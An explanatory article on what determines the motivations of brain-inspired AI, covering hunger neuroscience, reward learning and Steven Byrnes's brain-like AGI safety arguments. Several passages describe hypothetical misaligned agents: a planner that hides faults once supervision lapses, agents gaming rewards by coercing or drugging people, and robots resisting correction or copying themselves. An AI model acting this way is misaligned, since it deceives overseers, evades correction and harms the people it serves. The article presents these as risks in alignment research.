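# Which details of the brain matter for the motivations of brain-inspired AI

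## Levels of description in a brain and the meaning of motivation

Brain-inspired AI is a loose name for artificial systems built by copying a brain or borrowing the principles by which brains learn and choose. Several ideas in early deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks on data) came from neuroscience, and some researchers expect future systems to resemble brains much more closely than today's do. Such a system might have motivations in roughly the sense that animals do. Researchers disagree about which biological facts one would need to say what those motivations were, and in particular whether the system would care about anyone else.

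Suppose engineers built a machine that learns as a human brain does. It starts out knowing almost nothing, explores, forms concepts, makes plans, and after some years understands the world about as well as an adult. What it wants might depend on facts of very different sizes and kinds: the chemistry or wiring of the brain that inspired it, whatever rule marks some experiences as good and others as bad, whether it has a body to keep alive, or how people treated it while it was learning.

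### Hunger from molecules to the whole brain

A level of description is how finely one describes a brain. Hunger illustrates the levels well because biologists have traced it from hormones to behaviour, mostly in mice.

The smallest level of description that matters here is the molecule. *Brain circuits for promoting homeostatic and non-homeostatic appetites* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2022) explains that two hormones signal much of the body's energy supply. Fat cells release leptin, roughly in proportion to the body's fat stores, and leptin reduces eating. The stomach releases ghrelin, which increases appetite, peaks before a meal and drops back within an hour of eating. Animals without the leptin gene eat far more than normal and grow very heavy, and leptin treatment fully reverses this. Ghrelin injections make animals eat, but mice that cannot produce ghrelin eat about as much ordinary chow as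 other mice, perhaps because other mechanisms compensate.

Both hormones act on AgRP neurons, a type of cell in the hypothalamus, which is a small region at the base of the brain. These neurons are named after agouti-related peptide, a small protein-like signal that they release. Stimulating them makes animals search for food and eat intensely, and inhibiting them stops animals from eating, according to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. But eating does not always depend on these neurons. Mice that lose them starve on standard chow, but Ahn and colleagues report that the loss barely changes how much the mice eat of a diet rich in fat and sugar.

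Synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, are one level up. Ghrelin also acts on the nerve endings that excite AgRP neurons, where it starts a self-sustaining chemical loop. The AgRP neurons then stay active even after experimenters wash the ghrelin away, until an opposing population, the POMC neurons, shuts the loop down. Ahn and colleagues liken this to a flip-flop, an electronic component that stays in one of two states until it is switched. A brief ghrelin signal can therefore produce a lasting state of wanting food.

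At the level of circuits, AgRP neurons send inhibitory connections to at least four other areas. In one of them, the paraventricular hypothalamus, AgRP and POMC neurons have opposite effects on the same target cells. Ahn and colleagues left open which of the four connections AgRP neurons need to produce eating.

The coarsest level of description is the architecture of the whole brain, meaning which large systems exist and what passes between them. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* describes experiments in which researchers switched on AgRP neurons in mice while measuring dopamine, a chemical signal closely tied to reward, in a region that helps to guide choice. Switching on these neurons made the dopamine response to food much larger. The response to a new kind of chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience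 of the pellets, while the response to a plastic tube did not increase. This evidence suggests that hunger makes things more attractive only if the animal has already learned that they are food, which could not be discovered by studying the hypothalamus alone.

### Marr's three levels

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* sets out the vision researcher David Marr's scheme, which divides explanations of the brain in another way, by the kind of question they answer. The computational level describes the task, meaning what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that carry out the task, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that perform those steps. For hunger, the task is to keep the body supplied with energy. One possible algorithm compares the expected benefits of available actions and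 gives food more weight as reserves fall. The implementation includes leptin, AgRP neurons and their synapses.

Molecules, cells, synapses and networks all belong to Marr's implementation level, so his three levels do not correspond to differences in physical size. *Levels of biological plausibility* reports widespread confusion over what a level is and how levels relate, and much of that confusion could easily arise here. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates can both perform it, using different algorithms suited to their hardware, but the mathematics is the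 same.

Marr thought the top level the most important and the most neglected, because the structure of the computations behind perception depends more on the problem than on the hardware. It is harder to justify ignoring most of biology on these grounds when studying motivation. The physics of light and surfaces does much to determine what a good solution looks like in vision, but no comparable fact determines what a mind should want. Mice evolved to keep their bodies supplied with energy, and a machine with the same learning ability could have a quite different task. Finding out which task a given brain has may require looking at the parts that define it. Marr's levels are also less separate than his scheme suggests. *Computational Psychiatry* points out that some calculations are so laborious for neurons that a brain has to approximate them, in which case the hardware constrains the algorithm.

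### The parts of the brain

Only a few regions come up repeatedly in arguments about motivation.

| Part | What it does, in brief |
|---|---|
| Cortex | Learns a model of the world; supports perception, thought and planning |
| Hippocampus | Stores memories of events and replays past experience |
| Striatum | Learns which situations and actions lead to reward; helps to select actions |
| Amygdala | Learns which cues signal threat or other emotionally important events |
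| Cerebellum | Learns to predict and time movements, among other things |
| Hypothalamus | Monitors the state of the body; drives hunger, thirst, mating and other basic behaviour |
| Brainstem | Runs reflexes and vital functions; its upper part, the midbrain, holds many of the dopamine neurons |

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, groups most of these regions into a learning subsystem and assigns the hypothalamus and brainstem to a steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives and reflexes. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes this division in the magazine Asterisk.

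### Reward, value, plan and goal

"Wanting" is hard to define for a machine. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has more exact terms. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened to the agent, and the reward function is the rule that assigns it. The value of a state, or situation, is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If g is a discount factor between 0 and 1, a state that leads to rewards r1, r2 and r3 has the value r1 + g·r2 + g²·r3.

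A plan is a course of action whose results the agent predicts before acting. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent predicts these results with a learned model of the world and picks the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. With a discount factor of g = 0.9 per step, a plan that brings a reward of 1 at the third step scores 0.81, so the agent prefers it to a plan that brings 0.7 at the first step. A goal is an outcome that the agent represents and chooses plans to achieve. One can then describe an agent's motivation by saying which outcomes it values, which goals it forms, and how it trades them off.

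Values have to come from somewhere, and agents usually learn them. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, uses the reward prediction error:

d = r + gV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent had assigned to the state it is leaving, r is the reward it receives on the way, and V(s′) is the value of the state it enters. For example, a mouse has learned to expect a small reward from pressing a lever, so V(s) = 0.4. It presses the lever, food arrives (r = 1), and it expects nothing more (V(s′) = 0). Then d = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The outcome was better than expected, so the mouse raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a half, the estimate becomes 0.7, the next error is 0.3, and the one after that is 0.15. If no food had come on the first press, the error would have been −0.4.

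The same rule also shifts the error to an earlier time. Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and food always follows. After learning, the state with the tone has a value of 1 and the state before it has a value of 0. When the tone sounds, there is no reward yet, but the error is d = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The food then produces no error because it is fully expected.

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue announced the juice, the burst came at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to appear, firing dipped at the moment it was due. Marblestone says in Asterisk that *some* dopamine responses closely parallel reward prediction errors, which leaves room for dopamine to do other things as well.

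The equation explains how an agent comes to value the lever and the tone, but not why food is a reward, because it takes r as given. In an animal, r can change even when the food stays the same. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* describes mice that had eaten freely and performed correctly on only 21.9% of trials for food. This rose to 64.8% when researchers artificially activated the mice's AgRP neurons, and the same kind of activation selectively strengthened dopamine neurons' response to food cues. The behavioural comparison used only five mice, but its result fits the other findings on these cells. Much of the disagreement over brain-inspired AI is about where r comes from and how much of an agent's eventual motivation it determines.

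### Innate drives and explicit goals

An innate drive is a source of reward or aversion that the genes specify, such as hunger or pain. The goal of getting out of debt is not an innate drive, because no gene encodes the concept of debt. A person has to learn that concept, along with banks, interest and the embarrassment of owing money. The goal forms when these learned concepts acquire value, and that value presumably traces back in part to drives to eat, be safe and be respected, through a long chain of learning.

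Mice show a simple version of the same division of labour. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* cites an experiment in which researchers used light to activate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice. The mice then carried out a sequence of actions that had earned them food only when they were fasting. Predicting this behaviour required knowing both the innate drive and the learned sequence.

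How far this extends is disputed. Byrnes argues in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. Someone could accept the story about debt and still doubt this claim, because experience might shape desires so much that we could predict little about them from their innate starting point.

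### Four kinds of brain-inspired system

The question also changes with the kind of machine. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's causal dynamics in enough detail to act as that brain would. If it works, it should have the motivations of the brain it copies, whether or not anyone understands them.

An agent with a brain-like learning algorithm would learn continually through some form of model-based reinforcement learning. It would not be a copy of any particular person, and its designers would have to supply the reward function. It could be as clever as a person without wanting anything that a person wants. Byrnes expects AI research to converge on this design, and Marblestone sees substantial overlap with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposals.

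Other agents borrow only a few mechanisms. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games used a version of hippocampal replay, the brain's rehearsal of past experience, and the kind of learning that the dopamine findings had made familiar. Its reward came from the game score, so studying the hypothalamus would not reveal the system's goal.

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are the least brain-like of these systems. *Position Paper* (2025) places them in a statistical and decision-theoretic tradition rather than a biological one, and Marblestone notes that the transformer, the network design they use, owes little to the brain. Developers also train them with rewards, so some of the same vocabulary applies, but those rewards do not come from anything like innate drives. Marblestone also concedes that if larger language models are enough for general intelligence,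 Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The case for studying the brain's drives to make AI safe therefore depends partly on what kind of AI people will build.

### Three ways for a detail to matter

People who argue over whether a biological detail "matters" often have different purposes in mind. A detail can help predict a motivation, be necessary for reproducing one, or be useful in designing a new one.

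The importance of ghrelin depends on whether the goal is to predict an animal's behavior, copy its brain, or design a new motivation. Ghrelin is useful for prediction because a mouse with high ghrelin is likely to look for food soon. It is harder to say whether a copy of a mouse needs ghrelin. Mice without it eat normal amounts of chow, which suggests that a copy could omit it. But a living mouse may compensate for the missing hormone, and a simulation of a normal adult brain would not do so just because a programmer deleted one signal. An engineer designing a new motivation, such as an interest in the welfare of a machine's users, probably doesn't need the ghrelin molecule, but could use the principle by which a simple bodily signal changes the appeal of things the animal has learned about. That principle might work in a system with no hormones.

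The four main views of brain-inspired motivation emphasise different things. Byrnes and those who agree with him hold that the source of the training signals matters most, so researchers should study the innate circuits that generate reward and can leave aside most detail of how the cortex learns. Advocates of emulation would copy a human brain closely enough to preserve its motivations, without first working out which details produce them. A third group ties motivation to life, and holds that a machine will not truly want anything unless it has something like a body whose condition it must maintain. The last group holds that what an agent comes to care about depends more on what it learns, and from whom, than on the drives it started with.

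## The case that the source of the training signals matters most

Steven Byrnes holds that, for safety, what a brain learns to pursue matters far more than how it learns. Suppose one team copies the cortex's learning machinery in great detail and rewards the result for making money, while another team uses different machinery but somehow gives its machine human sympathy. Byrnes would expect the machine with sympathy to treat people more as a human would. He explains this view in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he first published as a series of blog posts in 2022 and was still revising in 2026. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can work things out and get things done about as flexibly as human adults and societies can.

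Adam Marblestone reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In Asterisk, he divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored training signals, so he expects neuroscience's remaining surprises to be there. His claim is about where there is most to learn, while Byrnes's is about what makes a machine safe or dangerous. Someone who thinks there are still big surprises to find in the cortex's learning rule would disagree with Marblestone but could still accept Byrnes's view.

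### Two subsystems and the signals between them

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He describes it as learning from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and improve only with experience. Genes still specify a lot about it, including its large-scale wiring and learning rules, but they don't specify content, such as the concept of a bird or a friend.

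The steering subsystem has most of its content from birth, and it trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's probably learn in broadly similar ways. But if burying nuts is rewarding to a squirrel and social standing is rewarding to a person, the squirrel and the person will end up with very different skills and aims. Byrnes compares this to a game-playing algorithm that becomes good at chess or Go, depending on the reward and data programmers give it.

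Brains also use training signals other than reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Marblestone takes this as a hint that brains have trained their parts separately since early in evolution. He also describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

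The songbird example supports the idea that reward comes from an elaborate calculation, not just from food or pain. It also makes the reward function harder to write down, because the notes a bird's brain rewards depend on the song it heard when young and can't be worked out from its genes alone. Information therefore also has to pass from the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem, and Byrnes proposes that thought assessors, the learned predictors of innate reactions, carry it.

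Byrnes also argues that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex may come to respond to such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so its genes cannot specify a connection from them to the circuit for running. The reflex needs a detector in a fixed place, and the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that processes vision separately from the cortex, can provide one. Taste is also processed in two places, the cortex and the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, but Byrnes says he would build it into a machine on purpose.

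This argument works only if the cortex starts without content, which is controversial. The 2026 *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* names the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker among probable opponents. Other opponents think evolution "pretrains" the cortex, so that it can do useful things before the animal has learned anything. If they are right, some of what an animal wants might be built into its cortex, and a designer could not treat the cortex as an interchangeable learning device.

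The boundary between the subsystems is also partly a convention. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex and its neighbours instead of from the brainstem. He replied that when a connection between the two does something important, it is a little arbitrary which end we attribute it to. Programmers have less trouble drawing the boundary, because a reinforcement learning system has an explicit place in its code for the reward function.

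### The argument for abstraction

Another reader asked whether Byrnes would count a predictive coding network, whose layers learn to predict one another's activity, as brain-like, and what he would say about a neural Turing machine, which is a network with a separate memory. Byrnes answered that such choices are mostly too low-level to matter for safety. He thought it much more important whether someone trains the network by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right answers, or by reinforcement learning, and how the trainer calculates those answers or rewards. In Marr's terms, he was placing his work mostly at the computational level. The reasoning behind his answer goes roughly like this:

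1. A brain-like agent chooses plans by values it has learned from reward, so with experience these values come to track the reward function.
2. Many learning algorithms, given the same reward function and enough experience, arrive at about the same values.
3. Changing the reward function can therefore change which plan wins, whereas changing the algorithm mostly affects how fast the agent learns and how well it predicts.

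Suppose an AI system finds a fault in something it has built. Hiding the fault would earn a task score of 8 but cause other people 4 points of distress. Reporting it would earn a task score of 5 and cause no distress.

| Plan | Task score | Distress to others | Reward for the task alone | Reward for the task minus distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the fault | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Report the fault | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

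The planner hides the fault if the reward function counts only the task, but reports it if the function also subtracts distress. A different learning rule does not change which option scores higher in either case, provided that its estimates converge on the true scores.

That condition often fails. Suppose the reward function does subtract distress, but the planner has to learn the scores by trying each plan. Its estimates start at zero, and after each try it corrects the estimate for that plan by a fixed fraction of the error, as the mouse did with the lever. So far it has hidden ten faults and reported two. If it corrects half of each error, it now rates hiding at almost 4 and reporting at 3.75, so it hides the next fault, while a learner that corrects nine-tenths of each error rates reporting at 4.95 and reports the fault. One more try at reporting would raise the slower learner's estimate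 to about 4.4 and change its choice, but it will never make that try if it always picks the plan it rates highest.

More experience does not always help. Suppose two learners have seen thousands of faults, and the people who suffered always complained. One learner has come to treat the suffering as bad and the other the complaints, and their experience fits both lessons equally well. Then a fault turns up whose victims will never realise that the product was faulty. The learner that tracks suffering still rates hiding at 4 and reports the fault, while the learner that tracks complaints rates it at 8 and hides it. Which lesson a system learns may well depend on its network design and on what it learned earlier, which are details that the argument for abstraction leaves out.

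Byrnes accepts that this happens. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, he calls it goal misgeneralisation. An agent judges a new plan by its learned values, because the reward function only applies after something has happened. In unfamiliar situations, the learned values and the reward function can conflict. His example is a person whose learned values lead them to refuse a highly addictive drug, even though they would find it rewarding. If a machine plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, a correction afterwards may come too late.

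So the reward function only partly determines what an agent will want. The argument for abstraction supports the claim that a bad reward function will give almost any competent learner bad aims, but a good one will work only if the learner generalises in the right way. The reward function is still a sensible place to start, but safety researchers cannot ignore the learner.

### Why concern for others might be missing

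Byrnes expects a brain-like system to have motivations quite unlike a human's unless someone deliberately prevents it. A system probably needs some innate drives to become intelligent. He thinks curiosity is one, at least early in training, and a tendency to pay attention to people and language may be another. Developers will have to include these drives, and they will then add a reward for whatever they want the system to do, such as increasing a company's bank balance. They would leave out human social drives, because nobody yet knows how to write them as code and a system could make money without them.

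This prediction assumes that a mind can be highly intelligent without the usual social drives. Byrnes's main evidence comes from people whose social motives are unusual. He says he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and that they understood language, science and other people and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also say correctly what was honourable or fair, but it did not motivate them. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and SM, a patient with no amygdala, all have general intelligence but differ greatly in their social drives.

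The examples are not equally good. Autism and schizophrenia show that social motives vary, but not that they can be absent, since people with unusual social motives can still care about others. In Byrnes's own scheme, the amygdala is part of the learning subsystem, so SM's reduced negative social emotions cannot show what happens when someone lacks the innate source of a drive. The sociopaths are the most relevant example, but Byrnes relies on personal acquaintance with them, and he grants that they had some social instincts, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys.

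All of these people also got their language, schooling and science from people who mostly cared about teaching and cooperating. Their existence doesn't show that a whole population of people who care about nobody could have invented those things, or that a child with no interest in other people would become intelligent. But the evidence does support the view that an adult can be very capable while caring little about others. This is enough to make Byrnes's worry reasonable, because a machine could take its knowledge from human society in the same way.

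Byrnes also supports this conclusion with the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. He points out that if programmers always set its reward to zero, it would act at random forever and would not start fighting for justice. This shows that an agent needs some reward, but not that the reward has to be social. An agent with an ordinary task reward might learn to cooperate because cooperating earns it more reward.

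Byrnes responds that such cooperation lasts only as long as it is advantageous. In the earlier example, suppose that the planner's reward ignores distress but the planner would lose 10 points if it were caught. Hiding the fault is then worth 8 − 10p, where p is the chance of getting caught. The planner reports the fault when p is above 0.3 and hides it when p is lower. It might report every fault for years under close supervision and then start hiding them as soon as the supervision lapsed.

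Byrnes also doesn't think that a machine would come to care about people by observing them. He argues that someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream or want to fit in. He says that trying to teach sociopaths empathy has only made them better at faking it. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* likewise rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough. The 2026 revision goes further and suggests mostly ignoring the machine's childhood environment, because a system that never stops learning will eventually settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and the real world. People who think that experience shapes desires more than innate circuits do would dispute nearly all of this.

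### Whether studying the cortex is a bad idea

Another reason Byrnes avoids working on the cortex is that he thinks the details of its learning algorithm would help people build AGI much more than they would help make it safe. He hopes these details will be the last thing anyone discovers about the brain. If researchers discovered the algorithm first, many groups could build powerful agents before anyone knew what reward function to give them. He would prefer researchers to work out the circuits behind human social instincts. He has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward, but practically none directly about what its reward function is.

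One objection is that safety researchers need some of these details. Two learners with the same reward can generalise differently, so predicting how a brain-like system will generalise requires knowing something about how it learns. Inspecting its motives may require this too. In a discussion under *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes explained that he feels entitled to assume that an agent keeps its world model and value function in separate, identifiable places, which is already a claim about how the learner works. A commenter doubted this assumption, arguing that values and planning can end up in the world model and that labels such as "critic" are misleading. Byrnes replied that he could give every part a meaningless name and still explain step by step how the system would turn against people.

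Research on the steering subsystem could also make AI more capable. Byrnes thinks that curiosity and similar drives are probably necessary for general intelligence, and that a competent researcher might find a workable set after only a few attempts. Someone who studied the brainstem to understand compassion might therefore discover drives that help others build a capable AI without compassion.

Byrnes's argument is more convincing as advice about priorities. Many people already study how the cortex learns and few study where its rewards come from, so another safety researcher will probably do more good working on rewards. The 2026 revision lists reward function design, the study of which rewards lead to which motivations, as a separate research programme, and Byrnes gives that programme four stars out of five.

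### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun's proposal for a brain-inspired AI includes a module that closely resembles a steering subsystem. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which Byrnes's 2023 post quotes at length, describes an "intrinsic cost" module that turns the state of the world into a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent tries to keep this number low over the long run. A separate trainable critic learns to predict future discomfort and so acts as a value function. LeCun keeps the cost module fixed to prevent the agent from drifting into bad behaviour.

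LeCun writes that the design of this module determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, so he and Byrnes agree about where motivation comes from. They disagree about the anatomy, since LeCun likens the module to the amygdala, but this doesn't affect how the machine would work. Their important disagreement is about how hard the module would be to write. LeCun suggests including versions of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social terms that would make it pleasant for the agent to be near happy people and unpleasant to see people in pain.

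Byrnes thinks pain, hunger and curiosity would work against human control. A robot that hates having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious robot has a reason to resist anybody who might keep it somewhere boring. The social terms would have to outweigh these reasons, and having the right term in the code would not guarantee that. In the fault example, if the planner counts distress at half its value, hiding the fault scores 6 and again beats reporting it.

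Byrnes also doubts that the social terms would do what LeCun hopes. LeCun says little about how to build them, so Byrnes imagines a plausible version in which people watch video from the robot and rate each frame for signs of human joy, praise or pain. Engineers then train a network to predict these ratings and put it in the cost module, where it no longer changes. An agent could get excellent scores from this network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thanked it all day. It might also find strange images that the network mistakes for happy people. To prevent such failures, the network has to rate new situations as people would, and the critic has to predict those ratings for plans that the agent has never tried. The agent's search for better plans would tend to find any mistakes in either.

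A commenter pointed out that the cost module might receive the agent's own concepts instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this could ease one of the problems, but people would then have to label internal states that are hard to read and that keep changing while the module stays fixed. Another suggestion was to slow the world model's learning until human understanding could keep up, perhaps so much that the model changed little over five years. That would give up much of what makes a brain-like learner attractive. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes further changes to LeCun's design in response to Byrnes. Byrnes objects that LeCun treats the cost module as a detail when it is the hardest part of the design, though he accepts that a good one may be possible, since human brains must have something that makes kindness rewarding.

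### The "Era of Experience" dispute

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that future agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Both are unusually well placed to judge what reinforcement learning can do. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and MuZero, and has since left DeepMind to found a company, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton won the Turing Award and supervised Silver's doctorate, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

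Silver and Sutton suggest, as one possible approach, building rewards from measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user could also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would gradually correct the reward. The approach is attractive because a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

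In his reply, Byrnes accepts their forecast about agents but rejects their account of how to control them. An agent that maximised the fitness reward could force its user to exercise under threat of death, or attach the step counter to a paint-shaking machine. Both are examples of specification gaming, in which an agent gets a high reward for something its designer did not want. User feedback should catch the misuse of the step counter, but it would be less likely to catch the hidden fault. A user who doesn't know about the fault will be satisfied, so the feedback will reward the planner for hiding it.

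The best defence of Silver and Sutton's plan is that engineers already train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. When an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by going round in circles, its designers could have tried a different reward. Byrnes agrees that this method works now and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail when agents plan well enough to treat their own correction as an obstacle, since they could then behave well during tests and act differently later. A lot therefore depends on whether people can find a good reward function by trial and error before agents reach that point, because Silver and Sutton's feedback scheme helps only with faults that people can see and still have time to fix.

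The good behaviour of most chatbots is weak evidence against Byrnes, because he thinks language models pick up human habits directly from human text. An agent that learns from reward would imitate people only if it wanted to. In 2025 he thought that most of a language model's abilities still came from this kind of direct imitation, and that callous behaviour was appearing in small but growing amounts as developers used more reinforcement learning. But in comments on *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he said he expected ordinary debugging to keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3. His warning was about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part, so a dishonest chatbot is not strong evidence for his view either.

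Byrnes does not have a finished reward function to replace Silver and Sutton's. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers how programmers might put human social drives into an AGI's source code, including what would determine which virtues the AGI took pride in. To write that code, someone would first have to explain how a brainstem with no concept of a friend can make friendship rewarding.

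## How innate reactions could produce concern for others

Genes can make sugar taste good by wiring the tongue's sweet receptors to the brainstem, but they can't make friendship rewarding in the same way. In Byrnes's account, the neurons that represent a friend acquire that role through experience, as do the neurons in a mouse's visual cortex that respond to birds, so the genome can't wire them to an innate circuit in advance.

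This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Asterisk credits to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The general problem is how abstract symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. For motives, the problem is how learned concepts can trigger innate reactions. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that you are stupid. To understand the remark, you need to know grammar, some politics and something about Rita, all of which you learned. But Byrnes thinks the remark hurts because of an innate wish to be liked.

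Large-scale wiring does little to solve the problem. The genome can send sounds to one part of the cortex and sights to another, but you may react very differently to learning that one person finds you attractive than to learning that another does, and the news arrives through the same regions in either case. Learning can't solve the problem alone either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks which remarks were insults, and something would have to recognise insults to produce that signal. Byrnes grants that one could conclude that the problem has no solution and that the cortex must have innate content after all.

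Some evidence suggests that crude innate cues can start the process. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that begins with a detector for one object making another move. The model labels the likely cause of the movement as a hand. With the help of an innate face detector, it then learns to tell where people are looking, because people tend to look at hands. This shows that a simple cue can train a more complex visual concept, but the model does not include concern for others.

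### Fear of spiders

Byrnes published his own proposal in 2024 and its third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026. He first explains the mechanism using fear of spiders, which requires no understanding of other minds.

A circuit in the midbrain, probably in the superior colliculus, responds to small things that skitter. This detector is crude and will react to a centipede but miss a spider that keeps still. When it fires, it causes physiological arousal (a state of bodily alertness) and turns the eyes towards whatever triggered it. People also become nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them, even though the detector cannot respond to language.

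Byrnes explains this with a thought assessor that receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict arousal. Each time the detector causes arousal, the assessor strengthens its connections from whatever was active in the cortex at the time, such as the concept of a spider or the look of a web. Later, the concept alone is enough for the assessor to predict arousal, and that prediction can trigger the real reaction.

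The assessor could easily learn the wrong thing, such as linking Taylor Swift with danger because someone was daydreaming about her when the spider appeared. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that the detector prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which drives the daydream out of the cortex before the assessor learns. One reader objected that a person would still become afraid of anything else they noticed, such as an exercise bike the spider had landed on. Byrnes agreed, but he thinks one such event would leave a fear of exercise bikes too weak to notice, and that the fear would grow if such events kept happening and fade after harmless encounters with the bikes.

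### A friend with bad news

Suppose Nora is working when her friend Tom comes in and says hello. He looks miserable because he has just failed his driving test. Byrnes's mechanism takes four steps to turn this into something Nora's hypothalamus can react to.

The first step uses innate detectors of other people. Tom's face activates one in or near the superior colliculus, and his voice activates another in the inferior colliculus, a nearby area that processes sound. Both trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, a fast and involuntary shift of attention, which he places somewhere in the hypothalamus. He considers this step "rock-solid" because nearly all animals innately treat their own species differently, as in mating and fighting. This behavior is good evidence for the detectors but weaker evidence that they all trigger a single reflex. Researchers could test this by tracing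 the outputs of the face and voice detectors. If the two shared no target, Byrnes would be wrong about the reflex.

In the second step, thought assessors extend the reach of these detectors. Nora's assessors have learned to predict the social attention reflex from Tom's name or a message on her phone, so she can react to his news when he is miles away. Byrnes puts most of these assessors in the amygdala, the lateral septum (a region deep in the forebrain) and part of the nucleus accumbens, which belongs to the striatum. He thinks the teaching signal is probably dopamine. He is as confident of this kind of learning as he is of the detectors, but much less sure where it happens. If animals still learned new bodily reactions to sights and sounds while experimenters silenced all of these regions, that would be strong evidence against his proposal.

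The third step happened earlier in Nora's life, when she was miserable herself. As she paid attention to her own body, her cortex formed a concept of misery, and a thought assessor learned to associate it with displeasure signals in her steering subsystem. Byrnes proposes that the assessor learns only while she is attending to her own bodily feelings. When she reads about a furious character in a novel, her concept of anger is active but her body may be calm, so learning then would weaken a useful link. He suspects that the chemical signal acetylcholine helps direct attention and may also switch learning on and off. He suggests that the assessor is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, but he also lists several other places and says that he really doesn't know. He feels "pretty good" about this step and the next, but they are newer than the others. This step would be refuted if recordings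 showed that the assessor keeps adjusting while an animal attends to something other than its own body.

In the last step, Nora's brain reads out Tom's feeling. When the social attention reflex fires, her attention shifts away from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her concepts of feelings don't have to match her own state, so the ones that become active are those that fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom. She has learned that misery goes with slumped shoulders and failed tests, so her concept of misery becomes active. The assessor then produces a weaker version of the signal it produces when she is miserable. The active reflex also opens a gate, and the steering subsystem treats the signal as information about someone else.

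Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he says "simulation" may be too strong a word because Nora doesn't have to imagine being Tom. The signal could contribute to envy or gloating just as well as to kindness. In his view, ordinary empathy begins when the prediction is strong and lasting enough for Nora's feelings to match Tom's.

He has no firm view of the anatomy here, but mentions serotonin as one chemical that might turn attention away from the body. He does draw the definite prediction from this step that innate social reactions can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or thinks. This is because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for objects such as saxophones. He would find it hard to explain an innate reaction to the mere fact that someone else was looking at a saxophone.

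### The compassion and spite circuit

The steering subsystem now has a signal that somebody else is unhappy. Byrnes proposes a circuit that turns this signal into reward, roughly as follows:

```
if the social attention reflex is active:
    feeling = the other person's apparent pleasure (+) or displeasure (-)
    reward  = liking * importance * feeling
otherwise:
    reward  = 0
```

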